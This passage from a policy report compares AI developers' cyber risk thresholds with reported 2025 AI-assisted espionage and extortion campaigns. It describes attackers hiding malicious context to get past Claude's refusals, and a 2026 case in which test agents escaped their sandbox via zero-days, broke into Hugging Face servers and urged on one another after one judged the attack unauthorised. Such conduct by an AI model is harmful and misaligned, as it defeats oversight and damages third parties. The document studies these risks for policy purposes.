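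GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations, used the scaffold most similar to the espionage campaign's. A lead agent divided the work among many other agents, and the system kept records so that it could resume later. Two members were undergraduates, but they were hardly beginners, since one had interned at a security company. Separately, a lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 political and related organisations and got into at least 14, or a third of them. The espionage campaign got into about an eighth of its targets, but the activist may have chosen easier ones.

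CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* gave these cases a wide audience but overstated some details. CyberScoop reported that the Russian operation had "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count included some that appeared only in planning or reconnaissance. It also attributed the Chinese group's search for security flaws to two undergraduates, although Anthropic described a larger group.

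The cases are good evidence that several unconnected groups could run agents against many victims by 2026. They don't show how common this had become, because Anthropic selected them for being unusual. Even if every kind of attacker had adopted the method, it could still have accounted for a small share of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) still described threat actors as typically combining AI with more traditional tools.

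In at least one case, the attackers skipped a human decision point that the spies had kept. Anthropic reported that GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor that moved from attacking hotel booking platforms to AI companies, ran agents that searched live web applications for flaws and exploited them in the same workflow, without human supervision.

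## What do the thresholds require?

The cyber thresholds that METR collected in December 2025 combined conditions such as how well defended the target was, whether the attack used previously unknown flaws, and how much damage it could cause, but none measured an AI's share of the work. Meta and Google have also replaced thresholds about full automation with thresholds about how much a model helps an attacker.

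### Anthropic had no binding cyber threshold

Both attackers used Claude, so Anthropic's policy mattered most. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force during both campaigns had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, but none for hacking. METR noted that Anthropic put "Cyber Operations" on a separate list of abilities that needed more investigation.

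Anthropic said this ability could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were finding new chains of unknown flaws, developing complex malware, and orchestrating extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. Since "enhance" is included, substantial help would be enough. "Destructive" fits the last example awkwardly, because a well-hidden intrusion need not destroy anything.

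Even if a model had matched the entry's description exactly, Anthropic would not have had to add any particular protection. It had committed only to consult experts, to consider limiting who could use the strongest models, and to test for the ability before or after release. Anthropic wrote that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear, and that stronger safeguards might turn out to be unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities.

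Version 3.0 replaced this policy in February 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the new version gave hacking its own threshold, but that would not change the rules that applied to Anthropic in 2025.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's wording is more detailed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was the company's first policy of this kind, and version 2 replaced it on 15 April 2025, before either campaign came to light. Under version 2, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI then gives two ways of doing this:

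- automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets"
- automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities"

OpenAI introduces the two alternatives with "including", which normally signals examples. If they are only examples, a model could also reach High by letting one person do the work of a team, even if it never ran an attack from start to finish. A stricter reader would treat the two alternatives as the whole test, and the framework does not make clear which reading is correct.

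The opening phrase matters on either reading, because a model could automate an attack without removing a bottleneck to scaling. If a model could take over Harrow Freight's network by itself, but each attempt cost $2 million in computing time, a criminal would find it cheaper to hire people.

OpenAI does not define "reasonably hardened". Harrow probably would not qualify, because its gateway is missing a security fix. It might if it installed fixes promptly and required two-factor authentication at login. The alternative about vulnerabilities applies whatever the target's defences and does not require the flaw to be new, but the model has to automate both finding the flaw and exploiting it. Scanners have found known flaws for decades, so a model that only found them would hardly remove a bottleneck.

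High also does not explicitly require that people stay out of the attack. OpenAI uses the phrase "without human intervention" in part of its Critical level but not in High, which suggests that High allows some human involvement. How much is unclear, though a person who directs every step leaves little for the model to automate.

The Critical threshold is much stricter, and a model can reach it in two ways. The first is to find zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, and build working exploits for them without human intervention. The model must be able to do this for flaws of every severity and in many hardened, real-world critical systems, but it does not have to use the exploits in an attack. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person supplies only a high-level goal, such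 as "Get Harrow's payroll data". Harrow would need far better defences to count as a hardened target, and the strategy would have to be new, not just a known sequence of steps carried out quickly.

OpenAI's closest description of an autonomous attacker is Long-range Autonomy, which is outside both levels because it is a research category, an ability OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. A model with this ability could carry out a series of actions long enough for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack "without being directed by a human", deceiving people where the attack requires it. OpenAI had previously covered this under a broader category called Model Autonomy, which it split up in April 2025. It made this part a research category because it thought its account of how the danger would arise was not mature enough. OpenAI therefore places no release condition on a model for Long-range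 Autonomy alone.

The levels apply to a model together with good software around it, called a scaffold. OpenAI promises to test with the best scaffolds available and with a version of the model that almost never refuses. It treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. So an attack that needed an elaborate scaffold can still be evidence that a model has reached High.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, called the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also criticized High for depending on automation, since AI might make human hackers far more powerful before it automates their work. That criticism is fair for the threshold's two alternatives, which concern automation, but less fair for its opening phrase about removing bottlenecks, since a model can do that by helping people.

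OpenAI later described High in a way that partly avoids the problem. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, which OpenAI published on 10 December 2025, describes a High model as one that can either develop working zero-day exploits that attack well-defended systems remotely or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Assistance is a lower bar than automation, because a model that only advised an attacker could meet it if the advice was good enough.

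The December wording is stricter in other respects. It requires the intrusions to be stealthy and specifies zero-days, while the April text covers any operationally relevant flaw. The same case could therefore meet one version and fail the other. The April text is still the formal test, because OpenAI presented the December wording as an explanation of the existing level.

Version 2 may be replaced soon. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, while version 2 was still in place, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in an upcoming model. Eleven days later it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It did not appear to have published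 the new version by early October.

### From full automation to uplift

Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* set a threshold that was harder to meet than OpenAI's High level. Its first cyber outcome was the automated, end-to-end takeover of a corporate network protected to best-practice standards, including full patching and multi-factor authentication. According to METR's excerpts, the AI had to achieve a goal such as ransom or the comprehensive theft of a company's critical intellectual property. Meta listed techniques the AI might chain together, including infiltration, privilege escalation, lateral movement and exfiltration. The attack also had to be either quick or much cheaper than the same service on the black market.

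Meta's threshold requires an AI to break into well-protected corporate networks with "complete end to end automation". 9to5Mac's *Meta says its future AI models could have ‘catastrophic outcomes’* summarised this as an AI that could break into any computer network without human help. The summary is right about the human role but overstates the range of targets, because an AI that can break into well-protected corporate networks may not be able to break into a military one.

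Meta dropped that condition in version 2, which it renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. A model now reaches the High level if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to one of the listed attacks. The target needs only the defences typical of its kind, and the attack must be much cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI. Running a whole intrusion autonomously is now just one example of an ability that could make such an attack possible.

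These changes allow more human involvement and weaker defences at the target. Harrow, whose defences were far too weak for the 2025 wording, might count now if most haulage firms are just as slow to install fixes. But Meta also made harm part of the outcome. The attack must cause large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss", and Meta gives no figure for either.

Meta's new text also lists extortion with fraud and scams, but the scenario under that heading mostly describes scammers who find victims, win their trust and move their money. A criminal who breaks into a network, steals files and demands payment better fits the outcome about network attacks, because Meta mentions both ransom and data theft there.

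Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) included a cyber autonomy level for a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with "a limited security posture". Harrow, with its unpatched gateway, is a good example of such an organisation. Google DeepMind acknowledged that people with little expertise could already attack these organisations, but worried that automation would make the attacks cheap enough to carry out at scale. A separate level covered models that let an amateur mount sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting national infrastructure.

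Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), dated 4 February, kept the autonomy level but loosened it. A model now had to "drastically reduce the cost" of end-to-end attacks, for example by fully automating them. Google counted the theft of critical information as an attack, so an attack did not have to disrupt any systems. A second level covered high-impact attacks, including those on organisations with strong security. To reach it, a model had to cut the attacker's costs or resources to a tenth or less of what they would be with 2024 AI tools.

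Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) removed the autonomy level on 22 September 2025, about seven weeks before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign. Google's version history doesn't include a reason for the change.

Google's one remaining cyber level concerns uplift. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps this wording in version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026.

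An uplift test can cover a skilled hacker who becomes far more dangerous with an AI's help but still directs the attack, a case Google's old autonomy level might have missed. An agent that automatically robbed companies like Harrow would have fit the old level easily, but now counts only if the harm is severe enough. The change makes sense for a policy about catastrophes, but Google's threshold no longer measures autonomy.

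Several other developers also defined uplift by the attacker's skill, as METR found:

- Microsoft's High level covered meaningful uplift to people of low to medium skill who wanted to carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks.
- Amazon's threshold was enough help for a moderately skilled person to discover new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation.
- One of Magic's tests imagined a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing. The student had to have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

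Under definitions like these, whether an attack counts can depend on who carried it out, because a state's best hackers might have succeeded without the model, while a student almost certainly would not have.

Most of these terms are hard to test. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, sets a much clearer threshold for autonomous attacks. An AI reaches it when it succeeds half the time on offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR cautioned that the document was not necessarily its idea of an ideal policy. A developer could measure this ability in a laboratory, but the challenges may leave out obstacles that stop real attacks, such as security staff who notice the intruder.

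### How much harm is severe?

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It uses this definition to decide which areas of ability to track, but the wording of High and Critical doesn't include it. A model reaches those levels through what it can do, so an attack that does little damage can be evidence that a model is at High. OpenAI also notes that it may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened.

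OpenAI applies a novelty condition at the same stage. It tracks an area only if the danger is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with older tools, such as those of 2021. It judges this for the particular scale, attacker and cost, so one person stealing the payrolls of a thousand companies in a week might be net new even if every technique was old, although stealing Harrow's payroll is not. Meta has nearly the same condition in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

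Google includes severity in its threshold but gives no figure for it, even in the glossary to version 3.1 of its framework. That version also introduced lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set these for weapons such as biological ones and for AI systems that might undermine human control, but not for hacking.

Google's framework also does not specify whether "expected harm" at a severe scale includes many small losses added together. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If a model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $200 billion attack, it adds $200 million of expected harm, the same amount as a thousand extra thefts of $200,000 each. The first case clearly involves harm at a severe scale, but the second counts only if Google adds the losses together.

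### California's test of human oversight

California has written human oversight into law. Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, after both campaigns, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The developers choose their own thresholds, but the law defines the risk. According to the text quoted by METR, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

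- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The dollar figure is more than a hundred times lower than OpenAI's, but the definition also restricts which conduct counts. The clause that covers hacking requires the model to act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and to carry out either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

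The clause applies only when there is no meaningful human oversight, which is a demanding condition. It could apply if Harrow's attacker only names the company and comes back the next day, but if he reads the agent's findings and decides whether to break in, he has probably supplied meaningful oversight. The law's other conditions are easier to meet, because it covers any cyberattack, regardless of the target's defences or the age of the technique.

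For weapons, expert-level assistance is enough to meet the threshold, even if a person directs the work. The hacking clause has no equivalent provision, so it would not cover a $2 billion attack in which a criminal closely supervised the AI.

The threshold also specifies a "single incident." If an agent stole $600,000 from each of 2,000 companies, the total would be $1.2 billion. Whether that met the threshold would depend on whether the thefts counted as one incident or 2,000.

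The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines hacking risk more broadly. It covers models that significantly lower the barriers for attackers or increase their impact, regardless of human supervision. Developers who sign the code must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached.

### The elements compared

The table sets out the conditions in each text. "Not stated" means that the wording contains no such condition.

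| Text | Stages covered | Human role | Target defences | Novelty | Scale | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High: end-to-end operations | All | Model automates the operation; some human involvement not ruled out | "Reasonably hardened" | Not stated | Removes a bottleneck to scaling | Not stated in the level |
| OpenAI, High: vulnerabilities | Finding and exploiting flaws | Model automates both | Not stated | Not stated | Removes a bottleneck to scaling | Not stated in the level |
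| OpenAI, Critical: exploits | Finding flaws and building exploits | No human intervention | Hardened critical systems | Zero-days | Many systems | Flaws of all severity levels; no harm figure |
| OpenAI, Critical: strategies | All | Person gives only a high-level goal | Hardened | New strategies | Not stated | Not stated in the level |
| OpenAI, Long-range Autonomy (research category) | Enough for a High-level threat | No human direction | Not stated | Not stated | Long series of actions | Not stated |
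| Meta, 2025: network takeover | All | Complete automation | Best practice | Not stated | Much cheaper than the black market, or quick | Catastrophic; no figure |
| Meta, version 2: network attack | Enough to compromise the target | Substantial contribution from the AI | Typical for that kind of target | Not stated for the technique | Much less cost or time than without frontier AI | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss; no figure |
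| Google, version 2.0: cyber autonomy | All | Full automation is one example | Limited | Not stated | Drastically lower cost | Loss of critical information is enough |
| Google, version 3.1: cyber uplift (same wording as 3.0) | Not stated | Help is enough | Not stated | Not stated | High-impact attacks | Severe; no figure |
| Anthropic, 2025: Cyber Operations (not binding) | Not stated | AI enhances or automates | Not stated | New flaws are one example | Extensive intrusions are one example | Destructive attacks; no figure |
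| California, Senate Bill 53: hacking clause | Any cyberattack | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision | Not stated | Not stated | Single incident | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss |

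## Did either campaign cross a threshold?

A safety framework binds only the developer that published it. Both attackers used Claude, so the thresholds of OpenAI, Meta and Google did not apply, and Anthropic had no binding threshold for hacking. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect after both campaigns. Comparing the campaigns with these texts can therefore only show whether Claude's actions in 2025 fit the wording developers chose to describe dangerous levels of ability. It cannot show that any developer broke a commitment.

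The table applies the elements that recur in the thresholds, taking Anthropic's account as accurate. "Unknown" means that Anthropic published too little to decide.

| Element | Espionage campaign | Extortion campaign |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds vulnerabilities | Met: Claude found a flaw in a target's server and confirmed it | Met: the agent scanned thousands of gateways and identified weak ones |
| AI exploits them | Met: Claude wrote and ran the exploit, after a person approved it | Unknown: the operator may have supplied the first access |
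| AI works at every attack stage | Met, though a person directed the final download | Unknown: the same gap at first access |
| No human intervention | Not met: people approved the main steps | Not met: the operator directed the work |
| Hardened target | Unknown: Anthropic did not describe the defences | Unknown: many gateways were weak, but Anthropic did not describe the defences behind them |
| New flaws or new strategies | Not met on the reported facts: mostly standard tools and familiar techniques | Not met on the reported facts: familiar techniques, with some custom malware |
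| Scale | Met: roughly 30 targets, several at once | Met: one operator, potentially 17 or more victims |
| Severe harm | Unknown: Anthropic put no value on the stolen data | Not met on the reported facts: most demands were for $500,000 or less |

### The case that the espionage campaign reached High

The espionage campaign comes closest to OpenAI's High level on the criterion for vulnerabilities. A model can qualify by removing a bottleneck to scaling cyber operations through automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws. Anthropic reported that the AI "autonomously discovered vulnerabilities in targets selected by human operators" and exploited them in live operations. In Anthropic's one detailed example, Claude found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and used that code to enter a real organisation's network, so the flaw was clearly operationally relevant.

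This alternative doesn't specify how well defended the target must be or require a new flaw, so a break-in through Harrow Freight's unpatched gateway would count just as one at a ministry would.

AI also eased some of the limits on attackers in this campaign. In *Never let a Good Sputnik Moment go to Waste*, digitalspirits listed three: few people have the skills, they can attack only so many targets, and each attack takes time. The spies were already skilled, so their campaign is little evidence about the first limit. But they ran intrusions against several organisations at once, and Klein thought the work would otherwise have taken about ten people.

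The human approvals do not rule out crossing OpenAI's High threshold either, because OpenAI's capability thresholds cover what an AI "might be able to help someone do" as well as what it could do on its own.

### The case against

Claude automated more than the discovery, even though people approved the exploitation. In the published example, it built and tested the exploit before anyone read its report. The operator only gave approval, and Claude then ran the exploit.

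A better objection is that people remained the bottleneck because every attack had to wait for them, but the approvals alone would not have limited a whole group to 30 targets. In Anthropic's two timed examples, the human reviews took seven to 30 minutes in total. At that rate, one operator could approve both steps for 16 to 68 targets in an eight-hour day. However, two examples are weak evidence, and checking Claude's false results must have taken longer than these reviews.

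Most of the targets also kept the attackers out. If Claude let the group attempt far more break-ins but complete only a few more, it removed a bottleneck on attempts but not on successful break-ins. OpenAI sets no success rate for High, but its definition uses the word "removes", which is stronger than "eases". Nobody can say whether Claude removed the bottleneck or only eased it without knowing how many organisations the same people would have breached on their own.

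The missing description of the defences matters here too, although this alternative does not mention defences. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the campaign as apparently the first publicly known case of AI carrying out multi-step attacks on "well-defended targets" by itself. It also cautioned that the AI helped to scale operations against existing gaps, such as unpatched systems or default passwords. Both statements can be true of the same organisation, since a bank with a large security team may have a forgotten server. But if Claude mostly got in through forgotten servers and default passwords, it did something that attackers could already do in bulk.

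Older tools also find and exploit known flaws, and nobody treats them as having crossed a threshold. Claude went further when it wrote code to exploit a flaw in a particular server. That example may not be typical, because Anthropic described only one such flaw and reported "minimal reliance on proprietary tools or advanced exploit development" overall.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the campaign on balance fits the vulnerability alternative, because Claude found and exploited flaws in real organisations. But a reader who takes the opening phrase to mean that a bottleneck has to disappear, and not just widen, could reasonably conclude that the campaign fell short of High. OpenAI would not decide from a single incident. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, decides by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

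### Direction or formality?

A model can also reach OpenAI's High threshold by automating end-to-end operations against reasonably hardened targets. Outsiders cannot confirm that the espionage campaign met this criterion, because they don't know how well the targets were defended. But Claude did work at every stage, so the remaining question is whether an attack counts as automated if it pauses for human decisions.

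Commentators have interpreted the gates in opposite ways. The security specialist Jeff Sims, quoted in airiskexplorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks*, thought the attack was "still gated by human reasoning in key decision boundaries", though he expected machines to take over those decisions soon. digitalspirits concluded that Claude could automate attacks end to end, against several targets at once. But the Anthropic passage digitalspirits quotes as support covers only reconnaissance, which came before the first gate, so it isn't evidence that the later stages ran without people.

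An approval is a formality if removing it would change nothing. If Harrow's attacker approves every report unread, a one-line script that always answers "yes" could replace him. But if he notices that the "administrator password" in the report is only a guess and sends Claude back, the operation depends on him, even if the correction took two minutes.

The length of the review is therefore weak evidence of whether the campaign crossed a threshold. At 240 words a minute, an operator can read about 500 words in two minutes and 2,400 in ten. An expert could spot an implausible claim in that time, but could hardly check the exploit code behind it.

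The gates also gave people different amounts of control. Before exploitation, the operator accepted or rejected a plan Claude had prepared. Before exfiltration, the operator chose which data to take, which shaped what the spies gained and looks much more like direction than approving a plan does. The choice of which organisation to attack is the least informative about autonomy, because even OpenAI's Critical level lets a person set the goal.

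The most useful evidence would be how often operators refused or corrected Claude, and what would have gone wrong if they had not, but Anthropic did not publish this. Klein said that operators questioned results that looked wrong, so at least some reviews were real, but he did not say how often this happened.

Even a count of zero refusals would need careful interpretation. At four decisions for each of 30 targets, the campaign would have had at most about 120 main approvals. If operators refused 2.5 percent of requests on average, they would still approve 120 in a row about one time in 20 (0.975 to the power of 120). Those rare refusals may matter a great deal to a group choosing which ministry to break into. Zero refusals could also mean that the operators were careless, or that Claude's proposals were good. To tell which, an investigator would need to know how many of the approved steps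 failed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, comes closest to a published verdict on this element. It cites the 80 to 90 percent figure but concludes that nobody had yet reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish. That conclusion is about fully automated attacks, a stricter standard than High, which allows human involvement.

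The review attributes the limit to AI's unreliability over long sequences. In research, AI systems have run irrelevant commands, lost track of where an operation stood and failed to recover from simple errors without help. The spies could address the last two problems because their scaffold kept the records and their operators could catch errors. If the operators often had to do so, the gates helped make the attack work, and "semi-autonomous", IAPS's word for the agent, is a fair description.

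### Critical and the other strict thresholds

On the reported facts, the espionage campaign did not reach OpenAI's Critical level, although it came closer on one element, development without human intervention, than the human approvals suggest. The first route to Critical covers building zero-day exploits without human intervention, but not using them. In Anthropic's example, Claude found the flaw and finished the exploit before the first human review, so it developed that exploit alone. But Anthropic did not report that the flaw was a zero-day, and one exploit falls far short of the required exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems.

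The second route requires a novel strategy and allows no human input beyond a high-level goal. The operators supplied much more. Having an AI run the intrusion doesn't seem to count as a novel strategy either. People, not the model, designed that arrangement, and OpenAI's examples of novel operations are new zero-days and new ways of controlling compromised machines.

Other developers' thresholds give mixed results, partly because they cover different things. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording of several. One of Microsoft's Critical conditions concerns a well-resourced expert who uses a model to develop and execute novel, effective strategies against hardened targets. The spies fit that description of the attacker, and close human control would not rule the condition out, but the requirements for novel strategies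 and hardened targets are again obstacles. The threshold of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is easier to meet. It covers automating powerful attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" in a way that could cause critical damage. The strength of the victims' defences is therefore irrelevant, and the damage only has to be possible. Access to government agencies could plausibly satisfy that requirement, depending on which systems the spies reached.

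Meta's 2025 threshold was not met because it required complete automation and the operators gave approvals. Google's version 3.0 depends on severe harm, which Anthropic did not report for either campaign. California's clause on hacking was not met for two reasons. Operators who could stop the attack after reading Claude's findings were probably exercising meaningful oversight, and neither campaign has a reported toll near the law's minimum. If the operators in fact approved everything without reading it, the point about oversight would be open to argument, but the lack of a large enough reported toll would still rule the clause out.

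### The extortion campaign

The extortion campaign is the weaker case for crossing an autonomy threshold because a person directed more of it and the record is least clear about the initial break-in. The alternative criterion, on vulnerabilities, requires the agent to both discover and exploit them, and only the discovery is clearly the agent's work.

The simulated samples Anthropic published also suggest that the operator supplied the method. The instruction file includes a seven-step checklist for each new network, from reconnaissance to keeping a way back in, and an instruction to always try common passwords once the agent has a list of users. If the real file was similar, Claude was following a procedure that a person had laid out, though it was free to choose the details. The samples refer to exploiting legacy and current-year vulnerabilities, which seems to mean known flaws.

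The case for a crossed threshold is stronger on scale. Anthropic wrote that a single operator could achieve the impact of an entire criminal team. Part of that impact came from analysing stolen accounts and pricing ransoms, tasks that are hardly mentioned in the thresholds. OpenAI's phrase about removing bottlenecks could cover this work, since analysis is a bottleneck for a gang that steals data faster than it can read it. But if OpenAI's two alternatives are the whole test, pricing ransoms doesn't count.

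The version of Google's cyber autonomy level that the company withdrew in September 2025 describes the campaign more closely than any other threshold. It covered drastic cuts in the cost of end-to-end attacks on organisations with limited security, and the theft of critical information was enough to qualify. The operator opportunistically looked for weak gateways and stole data. Nobody has published the figures needed to judge whether Claude cut the cost drastically. Google's earlier wording required full automation, so the campaign would not have met it.

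Whether the criminal's campaign crossed a threshold based on uplift depends on how skilled he was, and the accounts conflict. Jackson and colleagues described someone "with limited technical skills" who watched as the system attacked, while Anthropic called the same person sophisticated in its shorter post. Claude either gave a weak attacker abilities he lacked, which Microsoft's High level covers, or saved a capable attacker time. Anthropic's description is more credible because the company had the evidence and the instruction file suggests he was experienced, although Anthropic also claimed in its full report that AI can provide "instant expertise".

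The harm to victims is much better described in the extortion case than in the espionage case. Anthropic listed the records taken, the range of the demands and the threats made, whereas what the spies took is known mostly by category. A threshold based on harm would therefore be easier to apply to the extortion case, but the known sums are far too small to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

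Some thresholds use the word "destructive", which is also hard to apply here. The operator threatened to publish data and did not encrypt it. But the simulated analysis of a hacked institution lists destroying its backups and encrypting its whole infrastructure among the things the access made possible. If the operator had similar access in the real attacks, the theft was non-destructive because he chose to leave the machines running.

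### What the model could do and what the attackers did

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while an incident shows only what one group did with it. If Claude wrote a working exploit in September 2025, it was able to write one, but if the spies never let it choose a target, the campaign can't show whether it could have chosen well. "Not met" in the table therefore means only that the campaign did not demonstrate the element, and Claude may still have had the ability.

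Several things limited what the attackers could get out of Claude. They had to work around its refusals, and Anthropic was banning their accounts during the last days of the operation. They also hid the overall attack from the model, which, according to Anthropic, carried out the individual tasks "without access to the broader malicious context". An instance told only that it is checking a password for a security audit cannot plan the later stages of an attack. The deception that got past the safeguards may therefore have prevented Claude from showing how well it could direct an attack, which is the ability the Critical level covers.

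Still, the minimum that the campaign sets applies to Claude and the scaffold together, rather than to Claude alone. airiskexplorer reported that language models using Incalmo, a toolkit that helps them attack networks, fully compromised five of ten test networks and partly compromised four more. The models failed almost completely without the toolkit. A model's results can evidently depend heavily on software that somebody else wrote.

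Under OpenAI's rules, the spies' scaffold would not disqualify the result, but how much of the skill came from Claude depends on what the scaffold contained. If it only connected tools and stored records, Claude supplied most of the skill, and anyone could rebuild the scaffold. IAPS judged that Claude Code could not have run such operations alone, but that most of the added components were commercially available or open source. If the scaffold contained an expert's plan for breaking into a network, part of the skill came from the expert. Anthropic's account does not make clear how much of the planning Claude did, but according to MITRE's catalogue entry on the campaign, the operators broke the attacks into tasks.

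A minimum also doesn't measure reliability. A few successes in 30 attempts show that the combination could break into some real organisations, but not that it could do so on demand. Several thresholds, such as OpenAI's "many hardened real-world critical systems", require something closer to success on demand.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

An intrusion in July 2026 had no human attacker. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a zero-day in a third-party package manager hosted on OpenAI's systems, used it to reach the internet, and searched for the test's solutions.

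According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents collected exposed Hugging Face credentials, exploited two more zero-days and ran code on dozens of the company's servers. OpenAI called these "dangerous actions that no human directed". People had set the agents a hard exploitation test, but nobody chose Hugging Face as a target or approved a step. One agent stopped because it reasoned that the attack was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, without any person deciding whether to proceed.

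By the table's criteria, the intrusion meets the elements that the 2025 campaigns missed, because no human directed the attack and it used new flaws. It resembles OpenAI's second route to Critical, except that the agents were pursuing a test assignment rather than an attacker's goal, although OpenAI's account does not establish how hardened the systems were. The evidence is also better than for the 2025 campaigns. The victim detected the intrusion and disclosed it before OpenAI did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's post-mortem is 37 pages long and that a separate analysis by METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, is 91. However, OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

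None of this is evidence about the espionage campaign, which used a different company's model ten months earlier. Neither case is good evidence about what novices can do, because the spies were skilled and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that no outside attacker could use. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, nevertheless cites both cases in concluding that an attacker no longer needs skill to run an intrusion from start to finish at machine speed.

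### Published verdicts

No developer, evaluator or scholar appears to have published a finding on whether either 2025 campaign met a particular developer's threshold. Jackson and colleagues came close. They described both campaigns in their introduction and tabulated the thresholds a few pages later, but did not compare the campaigns with the thresholds there. IAPS and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged how autonomous the espionage campaign was, but without using the wording of any company's threshold.

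Anthropic made the strongest claim about the espionage campaign, which it believed was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". An attack "largely" without human intervention would meet a threshold that allows some supervision, but not one that allows none. Anthropic did not connect the claim to its own list of cyber abilities needing investigation. That list gives the example of orchestrating extensive, hard-to-detect intrusions. This fairly describes what the spies attempted, except that Anthropic did not report whether the victims found the intrusions hard to detect.

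OpenAI had a reason to assess Claude against its framework, even though the framework does not govern Anthropic. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk already posed by other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. To relax them because of the espionage campaign, OpenAI would have had to state that Claude had reached High, and no such statement is publicly known.

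## What had tests before release shown?

By the summer of 2025, pre-release tests had shown that Claude could solve many small hacking puzzles but had trouble completing a long attack on its own.

### Which versions of Claude the attackers could have used

In its reports on the campaigns, Anthropic named Claude Code but not the version of Claude running in it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 in August. The extortion campaign came to light in June or July, so the criminal probably used one of the May models or an older one, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7. If he was still active in August, he could have switched to Opus 4.1.

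The spies were active in September and could have used any of these. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September, probably after Anthropic had finished banning their accounts.

### Puzzles and simulated networks

Developers test hacking ability in two main ways. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle in which the solver has to break into a small system and find a secret string, the flag. A puzzle based on Harrow Freight might be a copy of its booking website with one flaw planted in it. These puzzles are easy to run and score, but each tests only one or two skills, and the solver knows there is something to find.

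A cyber range for Harrow would simulate the gateway, the file server and the payroll database, and the model would have to move from one to the next. This is much closer to a real intrusion, but ranges take a lot of work to build, so testers have few.

Both kinds of test usually leave out the defenders, which makes them too easy. At the real Harrow, security staff might notice a burst of failed logins and lock the account. The tests are too hard in other ways. Nobody tells the model that its "administrator password" is only a guess. The scaffold is usually simple, while the spies had one built for the job. A test ends after a fixed number of commands or amount of text, but an attacker can come back every day for weeks.

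Anthropic counted a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten would pass 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). The rule makes sense for finding out whether a model has an ability at all, but at Harrow the first 20 failed break-ins might expose the attacker.

### Anthropic's results for Claude 4

Anthropic reported results for five types of puzzle in the system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which describes the models' tests and safeguards. The models had a command line and standard hacking tools.

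| Type of puzzle | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Cryptography | 8 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| Insecure software on a remote server | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Reverse engineering | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
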